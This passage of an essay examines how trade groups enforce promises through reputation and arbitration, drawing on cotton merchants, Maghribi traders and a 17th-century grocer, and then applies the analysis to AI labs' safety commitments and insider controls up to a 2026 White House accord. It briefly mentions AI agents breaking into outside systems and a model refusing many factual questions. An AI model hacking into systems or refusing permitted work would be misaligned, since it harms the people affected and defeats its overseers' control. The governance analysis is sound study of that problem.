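Smaller traders often put up with poor treatment. Nahray was slow to answer letters, and one merchant spent a year asking him to sell some mascara. Others made excuses for him while they complained, and even angry correspondents usually wanted to keep dealing with him. A small trader with a serious grievance could take it to a panel attached to the Jewish court that included two local merchants. The panel could only recommend a settlement, but even a great merchant might be embarrassed to ignore its advice. Traders with the least power to damage someone's reputation therefore had the most reason to seek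 a formal hearing. A hearing may not have helped them much, since the Geniza scholar S. D. Goitein found that the more important a debtor was, the harder it was to make him pay.

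## Cotton merchants and mills

A small Maghribi trader could do little to make a great merchant pay. American cotton firms also differ greatly in size and power, but they put their rules in writing and let buyers and sellers each name an arbitrator. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, Bernstein (2001) used interviews, surveys and arbitration files to study this system and found that it had replaced the courts for most purposes since the mid-1800s. Of the five trades, cotton comes closest to companies policing other companies.

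Merchants buy cotton from farmers and from each other, and sell it to the mills that spin it into yarn. The Memphis Cotton Exchange, a merchants' association, had ninety member firms at the time of the study. Together they typically handled about 75% of the American cotton trade and 35% of the world's. Merchants often made deals by telephone and confirmed them in writing a week or more later, so until then each firm had only the other's spoken promise.

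### Rules that both sides wrote

Two associations with opposed interests, the American Cotton Shippers Association representing merchants and the American Textile Manufacturers Institute representing mills, wrote the Southern Mill Rules for cotton sales to mills. Both memberships had to approve any change. Bargaining was slow, but the associations agreed on 66 amendments between 1947 and 1990. Neither association required its members to use the rules in their contracts, yet 75–80% of the cotton that American mills bought was sold under them.

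If a merchant and a mill could not settle a dispute, the president of each association named one arbitrator to a joint appeals board. The two arbitrators worked from written briefs and documents with the firms' names removed, so they knew which side was the merchant but not which merchant it was. If they disagreed, they could appoint a third arbitrator. The board heard 28 cases from 1975 to 1996 and never needed a third arbitrator.

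That record suggests that judges from opposing sides can agree when the rules are clear. It may also be partly due to two people who worked well together, since one merchant sat on 17 of the 27 cases from 1978 onwards and one mill representative sat on 15. The board also had a reason to be fair, because it sent its opinions to every member of both associations, and merchants could have stopped naming it in their contracts if it had regularly favoured the mills.

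The Memphis exchange handled disputes mainly between merchants. Its seven arbitrators heard witnesses in person and, between 1978 and 1991, took an average of 39 days to decide a case. They were unanimous in 88 of 92 decisions from 1944 to 1991.

### What a firm loses by ignoring an award

A merchant who does not pay an award can lose membership of the association, which announces this on its premises or in its newsletter. If the association is one of the four regional shippers' associations, the national association also suspends or expels the merchant, and tells all its members and the other regional associations. Three of the four regional associations can also expel a member for defying another association's award.

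Twelve of the thirteen mills Bernstein asked said they would buy from a merchant who belonged to no association. But six said they would not buy from a merchant whom an association had expelled, and three said they probably would not. One mill called expulsion "usually a death blow". Most foreign buyers also refused to deal with merchants who were not members in good standing.

American competition law bars the associations from punishing a member who keeps trading with an expelled firm, so each member decides alone whether to join the boycott. This weakens the threat of expulsion, but it also limits the arbitrators' power, since members can ignore an expulsion they think unjust.

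The mills' association did not expel members for ignoring awards, probably because a mill could do good business without belonging. But there were far fewer mills than merchants, and news of an unpaid award soon reached merchants and their banks. The mill might then have to pay a higher price for cotton, pay cash before delivery or go without.

If these penalties fail, the winner can ask a court to enforce the award, though winners rarely need to, as in the diamond trade. Before 1920, courts did not enforce arbitration awards, so the associations could threaten only disgrace and expulsion. The system lasted for decades this way, although ties among cotton families were also stronger then.

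Insolvency is harder to deal with, because a firm that is about to close has little to fear from expulsion. The shippers' associations suspend insolvent merchants. As in New York's diamond trade, anyone who wants to come back must in practice repay other members in full. This rule cannot restrain a merchant who doesn't plan to return, but Bernstein thinks it makes merchants close to failure less likely to gamble with money they owe.

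### Social ties built on purpose

Until recently, most members of the Memphis exchange had offices on the same street and saw each other every day. As these ties weakened, the associations worked to replace them. Over the years the exchange sponsored a debutante ball, a yearly carnival, golf and domino tournaments, and a Cotton Wives Club with its own publication. Regional associations turned their conventions into family events. A merchant who cheated a colleague could therefore expect to see him again at social events, with both their families there.

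People also learned on these occasions who had paid late or failed to deliver. One merchant said people knew of most serious breaches within a day. Some associations also ran information bureaus. A member could ask the national shippers' association about a firm's honesty or finances, and its secretary would make confidential enquiries and pass on the answer without naming the source.

Three banks financed most of the trade outside the largest merchants. Before setting an interest rate, they asked about a borrower's reputation and the mills it sold to. A firm with a bad name could therefore pay more for credit even if its trading partners were willing to forgive it.

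The industry also ran an eight-week summer course that taught newcomers the main trading rules, and one lecturer urged them to deal only with people they knew and trusted. Many merchants hoped to pass the firm to a son or to become honorary members of their association. Like the diamond dealers' family firms, these hopes gave people close to retirement a reason to stay honest.

Some of this closeness depended on keeping people out. Critics accused the carnival of racial and class elitism, and it declined in the decades after Martin Luther King's murder in Memphis. Bernstein notes that laws against discrimination make it harder for a new industry to build an association whose members share the same background.

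### Clear rules, quick tests and second chances

Under American commercial law, a case often depends on whether a firm behaved reasonably, but the Southern Mill Rules use the word "reasonable" only once. Most are bright-line rules, which leave little room for judgement. A mill, for example, has ten business days to complain about quality and seven to complain about weight. Arbitrators do not require firms to act in good faith, and they seldom consider custom if the contract or the rules cover the point. This makes it fairly easy for anyone in the trade to tell whether a firm has broken a rule.

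The rule on damages is just as mechanical. The injured firm gets three price offers for the same cotton. It can then claim the difference between the contract price and the market price, plus half a cent a pound. Suppose a merchant agrees to sell a mill a million pounds of cotton at 70 cents a pound, and the price rises to 90 cents. The merchant could gain $200,000 by selling to someone else, but would owe the mill $205,000. In the inequality, the award makes *G*, the gain from cheating, negative.

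The mill could still be worse off than if the cotton had arrived, because the rules don't compensate it for idle looms or lost customers. In a 1996 case, a buyer claimed $158,500 for such losses and got none of it. Firms accept this partly because proving such losses would mean revealing their profit margins, suppliers and customers. The prospect of gossip and lost business has to provide the rest of the deterrent. Bernstein doubts that reputation alone could stop firms from breaking their contracts, because cotton prices can move so far.

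Quality causes more honest disagreement than price. Graders traditionally judged cotton by look and feel, and two experts could disagree about the same bale. Suppose a merchant ships good cotton and the mill complains that it is poor. The merchant cannot tell whether the mill is lying or the cotton was damaged on the way. If the merchant retaliates and the mill does the same, accidental damage to one shipment could end years of useful trade.

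To prevent this, the two associations set up a separate board to test quality. From 1972 government cotton examiners in Memphis did the testing. If the cotton failed, the merchant had fourteen business days to replace it, and the mill did not have to accuse anyone of breaking a contract.

A test can show that cotton is poor, but not whether the seller meant to cheat. Firms therefore tended to forgive small lapses, such as late deliveries and late payments, and watch for a pattern. They often made several such allowances before going to arbitration. Two mills said they would probably trade again with a merchant who had paid an arbitration award, after waiting a year or two.

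Cotton arbitrators' strict rules made it safer for merchants and mills to be lenient with each other. Suppose a truck reaches a mill an hour after closing time on a Friday. Letting the driver unload would cost the mill little and save the merchant from paying for the truck all weekend. An American court might decide that repeated favours of this kind had changed the contract, but cotton arbitrators would not, so the manager of the loading dock could help this time and still refuse the next.

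Firms that never compromised also suffered. One year in the early 1990s, bad weather made a particular quality of cotton scarce. Many mills agreed to take a different kind at a different price. Merchants became reluctant to sign long-term contracts with the mills that refused.

### Doubts about Bernstein's inferences

Johnston (2001), in *Should the Law Ignore Commercial Norms?*, admires the study but questions what it can show. The appeals board and the Memphis exchange each decided only about two cases a year, but that does not prove that the cotton system works better than the courts, because firms in most industries also settle nearly all their disputes privately. Bernstein does not compare cotton with a similar trade. Cotton firms have kept the system, which suggests that it suits them, but Johnston replies that most industries have not built a system like it.

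He also doubts that so few arbitrations can affect reputations much, especially if many involve firms that are leaving the trade. He complains that Bernstein does not give the number, but she does in a footnote to the published article. In 54% of the appeals board's cases from 1975 to 1996, the two firms clearly did not intend to deal with each other again, most often because of insolvency, a closed office, a change of ownership or a retirement. The same was arguably true of another 18%.

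These figures confirm Johnston's suspicion, but they also support Bernstein's account. If the hope of future business keeps most firms reasonable, most disputes that reach arbitrators should come from relationships that are ending. The last-round problem would produce this pattern too.

Johnston also thinks cotton is too unusual to be a model for other industries. He argues that a closed group can earn high profits by keeping competitors out, which makes expulsion costly. This does not fit Bernstein's evidence very well, since merchants described thin profit margins and the associations tried hard to recruit members. Johnston is more convincing when he argues that exclusion has little effect on a firm that others cannot do without, or on one that can easily move to another market.

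### The defaults after the price swings of 2010–2011

Bernstein's evidence comes mainly from trade within the United States. She thought reputation would be harder to use abroad, where deals were larger, the people in charge often never met, and firms dealt with each other less regularly.

The International Cotton Association (ICA), based in Liverpool, makes the rules for most of the world's cotton trade. If a firm ignores an arbitration award, the ICA adds it to a public list and forbids members to trade with it. Members who do so risk expulsion, a penalty that the American associations cannot use at home.

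Prices then moved further than ever before. They ranged from about 70 cents to $2.25 a pound within a year, according to the ICA's *Record number of arbitrations* (2012). Fox Business' *Insight*, a Reuters report, describes many farmers refusing to deliver cotton they had sold cheaply in 2010. Mills hurried to secure supplies and agreed to record prices, often for cotton that would not arrive for a year. When the price fell below $1, many mills abandoned these contracts.

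A mill that had agreed to pay $2.20 a pound for a million pounds of cotton could save at least $1.2 million by buying elsewhere. An award for the price difference would cancel that gain only if the mill paid it. Over two years, about 185 companies from almost 50 countries broke contracts and then ignored the awards against them.

The ICA received 242 requests for arbitration in 2011, more than five times its usual number, and Business Recorder (2013) put the 2012 figure at 247. Fox Business cites an industry estimate that contracts worth $1 billion, or 7% of yearly world trade, could be in default. According to Farm Progress' *ICA moves against cotton contract defaulters*, the American shippers' association said the defaults had cost US exporters alone nearly that much. Many mills, however, honoured their contracts at enormous cost or negotiated new terms.

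Earlier figures suggest that the threat of being listed had already failed many times before 2011, although Fox Business says it was often enough to prevent defaults until then. The Gdynia Cotton Association's *ICAC* (2011) reports that 420 firms were on the list that cotton associations around the world share. The associations had added 71 firms in 2009, after a price spike in 2008, but only 13 in 2010.

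Some mills may have been unable to pay. Cotton Grower's *Harmonization of Rules in International Cotton Trade* explains that when cotton prices fall, yarn buyers often refuse to pay the price they agreed to, which leaves the mill with expensive cotton and cheap yarn. In Bangladesh, which had the most defaults, lenders also withdrew credit, and the head of the country's cotton association called the defaulters victims of circumstance. A mill in that position may default even if it cares about its reputation.

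Others got around the boycott by setting up new companies, which the trade calls "phoenix companies", or by buying through middlemen, so that a merchant could sell to a defaulter without knowing it. A new company hides a defaulter's record, just as a new account hides a disgraced eBay seller's. The ICA created a small team to trace links between firms and defaulters, and in June 2014 it began to forbid members to trade with any firm that had a proven link. The ICA's *Bylaw 416* still allows members to deal with listed firms for some purposes, such as recovering a debt.

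Merchants also tried to reduce what a mill could gain by defaulting. Some persuaded mills in Asia to pay deposits of 5% to 10%. Those deposits would not have covered the price drop of more than half in 2011, but they would cover smaller drops.

Some merchants also turned to the state. Joe Nicosia, head of cotton at Louis Dreyfus, the largest cotton merchant, said, "We'll be taking people to court." Such lawsuits had been rare for decades, and merchants had little experience of foreign courts. In September 2012 the National Cotton Council (2012) and other American groups met senior US officials and stressed the need to enforce arbitration awards. The awards had lost much of their force because too many firms were willing to ignore them and accept the damage to their reputations.

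Business Recorder's *Cotton group introduces mediation to resolve reneged contracts* (2014) reports that the list had grown to more than 700 firms by October 2014, when the ICA began to offer mediation even to firms already on it. The list has since shrunk a little. The ICA's *List of Unfulfilled Awards Part One & Two* (2025) has 650 firms in November 2025, and its *List of Unfulfilled Awards Part One & Two* (2026) has 619 in May 2026, after 22 additions and 45 removals that year.

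Unpaid awards remain common. The ICA's *Arbitration Statistics* shows that over ten years the parties settled 63% of cases, before or after an award, and 37% ended with a firm on the list. Cases that finished in 2025 took 295 days on average, more than seven times as long as the Memphis cases Bernstein studied.

American mills faced the same fall in prices, and some American companies also ignored awards. But Fox Business describes American mills as prompt payers who would resist any demand for a deposit, which suggests that the domestic system held up better. Closer ties and better information may explain the difference. American mills may also have had sounder finances. And a merchant could take an unpaid award to an American court without first going through a foreign legal system.

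## What made the five systems work and what broke them

American cotton merchants and mills had settled most of their disputes privately for about 150 years when a price swing broke the cotton trade's international system in 2011. The other four systems also lasted a long time, but each ran into problems its penalties could not fix.

| | Ranchers | Whalers | Diamond dealers | Maghribi traders | Cotton firms |
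|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size and ties** | Rural neighbours, many from old local families | Captains from a few ports, often related | About 2,000 club members with family and religious ties | Merchants in several ports, each dealing with about 50 others | 90 firms in Memphis, with a shared social life |
| **Frequency of dealing** | Constant, on many matters | Occasional, at sea and in port | Often daily | Regular, by letter and shipment | Often daily, less so abroad |
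| **How others saw a breach** | Crop damage and a cattle brand | A rival's harpoon in the whale | Missing stones or an unpaid debt | Letters from other traders | A missed delivery or payment, or a failed quality test |
| **Typical gain from a breach** | $10 to $100 of grass | A whale worth $2,000 to $3,000 | From one stone to many years' income | Part or all of a shipment | The change in price since the contract |
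| **Penalty** | Gossip, then harm to the animal | A bad name at home, less help at sea | A posted photograph, lost credit, disgrace in the community | Lost partners and favours | Expulsion, dearer credit, a public list |
| **Role of courts** | Protected land titles, rarely heard trespass claims | Heard no reported American dispute over a whale at sea until the 1850s | Could confirm awards, though winners seldom asked | Heard some disputes, but had little reach overseas | Have enforced awards since 1920 |
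| **Cause of failure or strain** | An owner who did not care, and road accidents | Overhunting, and disputes over anchored whales | A more diverse market and less future work for brokers | By one account, a government decree | Record price swings |

### The four conditions as findings

The groups varied in size, and some of their members never met. But in each group, news of a breach could reach people who had something to withhold from the offender. The ranchers come closest to Ellickson's idea of a close-knit group, because they needed each other for water, fences and firefighting. The Maghribi traders fit it least, because they relied on a few well-connected merchants to carry news between towns.

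Close ties may matter less for spreading news of bad conduct than for giving the offender something to lose. Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, describes Seafax, a company that gives fish wholesalers the payment histories of possible buyers, so they can avoid bad payers without knowing each other. In Shasta County, by contrast, everyone knew about Frank Ellis's cattle, but he had few local ties to lose.

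Cotton gives the clearest evidence that repeated dealing helps a system work, because more than half of the appeals board's cases involved firms that did not expect to deal with each other again. The whalers' lawsuits do not correspond closely to the decline of their industry, so they offer little evidence that a system breaks when its members expect less future business. The diamond trade shows that a dealer can still have reason to protect his reputation at the end of his career, if his children will inherit it.

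A rancher's breach was easy to observe because stray cattle were branded. In the other trades, people could often tell that something had gone wrong but not whether it was deliberate.

Cotton merchants dealt with this doubt by waiting for a pattern. One told Bernstein that he had spread word about a firm that looked for any loophole to avoid a loss, but had kept quiet about one that delivered late because it had not understood that timing mattered. Waiting also makes gossip more effective, because listeners may attribute a single complaint to bad luck, while three close together support each other and do more than three times the damage. Making a false complaint is risky because the accused firm can ask why the accuser never went to arbitration.

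The stakes were limited in the ranchers' quarrels over grass, but much less so in the diamond trade. Benham's review of *Stateless Commerce* notes that one employee may hold untraceable goods worth $30 million a pound. The diamond trade therefore also had to rely on family and religious ties for enforcement.

International cotton traders had no such ties when prices collapsed. Even within the American trade, a sudden change in the money at stake could end a good relationship. About 18% of the American appeals board's cases came from a government subsidy programme that made large sums depend on who held the cotton on a particular day. Bernstein explains that one of the two firms then had more to gain from ending the relationship than from keeping it.

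Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another, but only up to a point. Everyone in the Sea of Okhotsk knew what Captain Parker had done, for example, but few captains wanted to punish him.

### Courts in the background

Richman separates private arrangements that ultimately rely on the state from those that rely on private penalties such as shunning. Ordinary commercial arbitration relies on the state, because a court will force the loser to pay. He puts the ranchers, the diamond dealers and the cotton merchants in the group that relies on private penalties.

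Richman concludes that private legal systems arise where courts cannot enforce the deals that traders want to make. He argues against the view, which he attributes to Bernstein among others, that trades build these systems to get quicker and cheaper judgments. A trade that wanted only this could write its own rules, choose its own arbitrators and let courts enforce the awards, as many do. It would not need boycotts, which make it hard for newcomers to earn trust. And if trades built private legal systems just to settle disputes quickly and cheaply, such systems would be common, but they are rare.

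He adds that Mumbai's diamond merchants had private enforcement without formal arbitration. One merchant told him that when two merchants could not agree, they found a senior, respected person in the industry to settle the matter. In later interviews, however, Jain merchants described arbitration within their community, so Mumbai and New York may differ mainly in how formal their arbitration is.

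Richman's argument suits diamonds better than cotton, because a mill cannot hide its looms as easily as a broker can disappear with a bag of stones, and American courts have long been willing to enforce cotton arbitration awards. He also goes too far in saying that the law's shadow played no role among the ranchers. Ellis built his fence only after an elected official threatened to change the law that applied to his cattle.

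All five groups dealt with most ordinary breaches through private penalties. But their members lived under states that protected property and punished violence, and courts or officials were sometimes available to deal with people who ignored gossip. The cases are therefore poor evidence of what a group could do without a state.

### Members and outsiders

The rules mainly protected people who could withhold something, such as diamond customers. They did less to protect civilians in wars funded by diamonds and later generations of whalers, who had nothing to withhold. The ties that held members together also kept honest newcomers out.

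Membership protected some people more than others. *What's So Private about Private Ordering* criticises research in this field for treating groups as uniform when their members have different incentives. The gap between great and small Maghribi traders supports this criticism.

### Evidence from survivors

Scholars studied these five groups largely because they had long managed with little help from courts. If a hundred other close-knit trades had tried the same thing and ninety had failed within a few years, most of the failures would have left few records, and the table above would look the same. Richman observes that most historical systems of private enforcement dissolved when public courts emerged, which suggests that the survivors are unusual.

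We can learn more from comparing cases within a trade than from its overall success. In Shasta County, informal enforcement worked better for grass lost to stray cattle than for highway collisions. It also seems to have worked better for the Maghribi traders where they had a postal service, and in 2011 for American mills than for many foreign ones. Other things differed in each comparison, but all three results fit the conditions.

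### The grocer who kept his customers

A harder test is a trader who cheated even though the conditions seemed to be in place. According to Kadens (2015), many cheats in premodern commerce went on doing business with great success. Her *Cheating Pays* (2019) reconstructs the career of one of them, the London grocer Francis Newton.

In May 1622 the Star Chamber, an English royal court, found that Newton had cheated on the weight of goods and containers for nearly ten years. It fined him £1,000, or about £169,000 in today's money, and ordered him to apologise before the Grocers' Company, his guild. His suppliers, customers and neighbours were in the room. Newton dealt repeatedly with many of the same people. They were closely connected, so gossip spread easily, and the guild could in theory organise a boycott.

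Yet a merchant sold him sugar within about a month of the verdict. His apprentices and old customers stayed with him, and fathers sent him new apprentices. When he died in 1630, he left land in the country and a working business in central London. The nephew who inherited the business had testified for him and later became a knight and a governor of the guild.

Kadens argues that theories of reputation rest on the unstated assumption that victims notice a breach, want to punish it and can persuade others that it happened. This often holds for large breaches, such as a failure to deliver, but often fails for small ones. A careful cheat takes a little at a time, and only from people who do not check. If a customer catches him, he calls it a mistake, pays compensation and treats that customer honestly from then on. Customers he has never cheated, and those who never noticed, will speak well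 of him.

Victims may also have reasons to keep quiet. In 1582, a man refused to name the person who had passed him forged bills of exchange, because the forger owed him money and could not have repaid it if the truth came out.

The inequality gives the same result. Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the future worth nine rounds of honest profit. A cheat takes a tenth of one round's profit and has a one in fifty chance of getting caught. If caught, he loses half his future dealings. His expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × 9, or 0.09 of a round's profit, less than the 0.1 he gains. Small stakes therefore do not guarantee honesty, because a small breach is often hard to see and easy to excuse.

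Newton's later career is less damaging to the theory than it first appears, because diamond dealers and cotton merchants also take back people who pay what they owe, and Newton had suffered a heavy and very public punishment. If he gave fair weight afterwards, his customers had little reason to leave. But this does not explain how he cheated for almost a decade, and his eventual punishment came from a royal court rather than a boycott. Kadens also accepts that reputation may restrain large breaches, so her case limits the theory more than it refutes it.

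Gossip can also fail by giving the same person two reputations. In *The Dark Side of Reputation* (2019), Kadens describes a trader, Skynner, whom some people considered a fraudster. Others could believe his side of the story, and he stayed in business. Kadens argues that merchants could create trust easily, partly because potential partners looked only at superficial signs of it. McAdams and Rasmusen make the more general point that a person can gain esteem without behaving well, by fooling others. Arbitrators can correct such impressions only after a victim has noticed the breach and brought a case.

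A system can work even if some people cheat. Kadens argues in a later essay that no measure against fraud has ever fully succeeded (abstract reproduced in Ernst 2023, *Kadens on Fraud Prevention in Historical Perspective*). Societies and traders tolerate some fraud because prevention is also costly. Tolerating it is sensible when a grocer gives short weight, but much less so where a single breach could do enormous damage.

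### Where the penalties come from

Expulsion hurts only if membership is worth something. The established trades had already made membership valuable, but a new association has not yet given its members anything to lose, so *v* in the inequality is close to zero. Members then have little reason to obey the rules, and without obedience the association may never become valuable.

Aviram (2003) argues in *Non-Spontaneous Evolution of Private Legal Systems* that, for this reason, such systems typically cannot form from nothing. Most build on an institution that already benefits its members. Such an institution often begins with social or religious activities, whose rules are easy to enforce, and later adds rules that set members' interests against each other. A member who breaks a new rule then risks losing the old benefits.

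In later work, Aviram concludes that which systems develop depends more on the cost of enforcement than on the quality of the rules. A group may lack a rule that would benefit all its members because punishing the first person to break it would cost too much. He applied this argument to private cybersecurity associations in 2005. Security rules are usually expensive to enforce, so he proposed that governments subsidise only associations likely to enforce them effectively. Associations that already do something else their members value are more likely to manage this.

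The five cases mostly fit. Diamond dealers and Maghribi traders shared a religion, and Nantucket's whalers were often related. Aviram also notes that groups sometimes invent rituals and symbols to suggest a shared identity. The Memphis cotton exchange's carnival and debutante ball look like examples, though the exchange's members already had business ties.

Other scholars give spontaneous order more credit. Druzin argues in *Law Without the State* that legal order can emerge within commercial systems as traders adjust their contracts and test the rules through repeated deals. Bertolini's *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Private Law* (2024) sets out conditions under which efficient norms can arise without a central enforcer.

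These views conflict less than they seem to, because a rule and the penalty for breaking it can have different origins. Whalers appear to have worked out their customs at sea, while much of the pressure to follow them came from families and employers at home. Some rules, such as driving on the right, need almost no penalty. Aviram's objection matters most for rules that people would profit from breaking.

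### Questions to ask about any group

The following questions apply the four conditions to a particular group and a particular rule. The answers may differ between rules, as they did for cattle in a field and cattle on a highway.

1. Who would learn of a breach? It is not enough for people to see that something went wrong. They also need to know who was responsible and have some idea whether it was deliberate.
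2. How soon would they learn? Cotton merchants heard of most serious breaches within a day, while Newton's short weights went unpunished for years. Late discovery may still deter a person who expects to be around, but it does nothing for those harmed in the meantime.
3. Who would lose by punishing the offender? A rancher could telephone a neighbour at almost no cost. A firm that gives up its best supplier pays a real price, and may decide to leave the punishment to others.
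4. What would the offender lose? The answer depends on what that person values and how long they expect to stay. A threat that frightens a young dealer with children in the trade may mean nothing to someone who is about to leave.
5. Who bears the harm? If the victims are outsiders, they may have nothing to withhold. Members must then have some reason of their own to punish a breach that did not hurt them.

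## Promises among rival AI labs, from 2023 to the 2026 White House accord

Rival AI labs buy computing from each other, own shares in each other and exchange warnings about threats, so they have something to withhold from a lab that loosens its insider controls. It is less clear that they would withhold it over a breach of this kind of rule, or that the loss would outweigh what the lab gained by loosening the controls.

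The leading American labs are Google, Meta, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, but they matter here mainly because they rent out computing power. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips.

### What the labs exchange

Computing contracts are by far the largest exchange. In late 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips and to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, while OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion from Amazon over seven years. Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. By the end of that year Nvidia had invested in OpenAI and xAI and had promised to invest in Anthropic.

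A supplier that cut off a lab's computing could halt much of the lab's research. But the supplier would lose one of its biggest customers and reduce the value of its own shares to punish a breach that had not harmed it. Anthropic could also do much less harm to Google than Google could do to Anthropic, just as a small Maghribi agent could do little to a great merchant in Fustat.

Labs also share information about safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum supports independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement among members to share information. Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works.

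In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found several OpenAI models more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Rivals will evidently let each other look for faults and publish them. But these tests examined how a model responds to a user, so they could not reveal whether an executive at either lab can use an unreleased model without anyone reading the logs.

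An example with invented numbers illustrates how much these exchanges might deter. Suppose a lab values its rivals' warnings and cooperation at $50 million a year, with a discount factor of 0.8 because the arrangement may not last. Being excluded would then cost the lab $200 million. Suppose also that strict insider controls would delay a new model by a week, and that the model will add 10% to the lab's revenue of $40 billion a year. Skipping the controls would gain the lab about $77 million. The threat of exclusion would deter this if rivals were certain to find out. If the chance of their finding out were one in ten, the expected loss would be only $20 million, and the lab would skip the controls.

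### Refusals to deal and public criticism

Labs have refused to deal with each other, but for business reasons. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tools, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for safety tests. Two months earlier, Anthropic had cut its supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy.

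Anthropic could act quickly because it could see how customers were using its own product, but it cannot see what OpenAI's staff do with OpenAI's models. No other lab joined in the punishment, and it does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much, which released GPT-5, its next major model, within a week.

Gossip has targeted a safety lapse at least once. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing any results from safety tests. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless. xAI published a short safety report in August. The criticism may have helped prompt the report, although xAI may have intended to publish one anyway. Barak and Marks were speaking for themselves, and neither of their employers is known to have withheld anything from xAI. Anyone could also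 see that the report was missing, whereas outsiders can rarely see whether an insider control is missing.

### Promises from 2023 to early 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine others joined later. One commitment was to invest in "insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased model weights.

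*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 52% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. A zero does not prove weak security, because a company with excellent but secret controls would also score zero. Rivals reading the same documents could not tell the two apart either, so *p* in the inequality was probably close to zero for this promise. No rival is known to have punished a low scorer.

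At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in February 2025. Each promised to say which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep those risks within limits. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline and finished its policy in August 2025. Again, there is no sign that another lab penalized it for the delay.

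In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own safety requirements if another lab released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the other lab's. This is a reasonable way to stay competitive, but a poor punishment. It resembles the contagion in Kandori's model, where people who meet a cheat start cheating others. Here the extra risk would fall mostly on the public, and the careless lab might lose nothing.

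In early 2026, Anthropic retreated from a stronger promise, made in 2023, to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He adds that OpenAI faced the same problem and responded by spending less time testing models before release.

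Rivals did have a motive to punish these retreats, because a lab that spends less on safety can release models sooner and take their customers. But copying the lab is easier than punishing it, and its retreat gives them an excuse for their own. A cotton merchant, by contrast, gains nothing by copying a mill that has refused to pay.

Membership of these arrangements has also shifted from one to the next.

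| Company | 2023 White House commitments | 2024 Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Amazon, Microsoft** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **xAI** | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Nvidia** | Yes | Joined later | No | Yes |

Four companies belong to all of them. A boycott by those four would leave out the two largest sellers of cloud computing.

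### The accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Safety failures, including a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, had led to calls for regulation that summer.

The companies largely wrote the accord themselves. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon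 were at the lunch, but neither company signed.

Cotton firms wrote their own rules too, but merchants and mills had opposing interests and each side could reject a change. The accord's signatories all develop AI models or sell the chips to run them, so none of them had a strong commercial reason to ask for stricter terms. Only the government represented the people a misused model might harm.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that companies should establish. The accord gave no dates for them, but on 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the White House's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

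| Layer | What it should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| **Internal team** | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| **Outside auditor** | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
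| **Board committee** | Receive reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aims to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The internal controls cover what models do, not what people at the lab do with them. Published accounts of the accord mention cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems they should not, but not who may copy model weights or whether anyone reviews an executive's use of an unreleased model. A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord and still have weak insider controls. The other layers would help check insider controls if companies chose to include them, and the minimum standards due by 31 January may show whether any do.

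The board committee is the only layer above the chief executive, so it is the most relevant to misuse by a lab's leaders. Its power depends on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. The promise about the committee is also the weakest of the promises with a date. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet.

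### A "morally binding" promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any way to enforce the accord.

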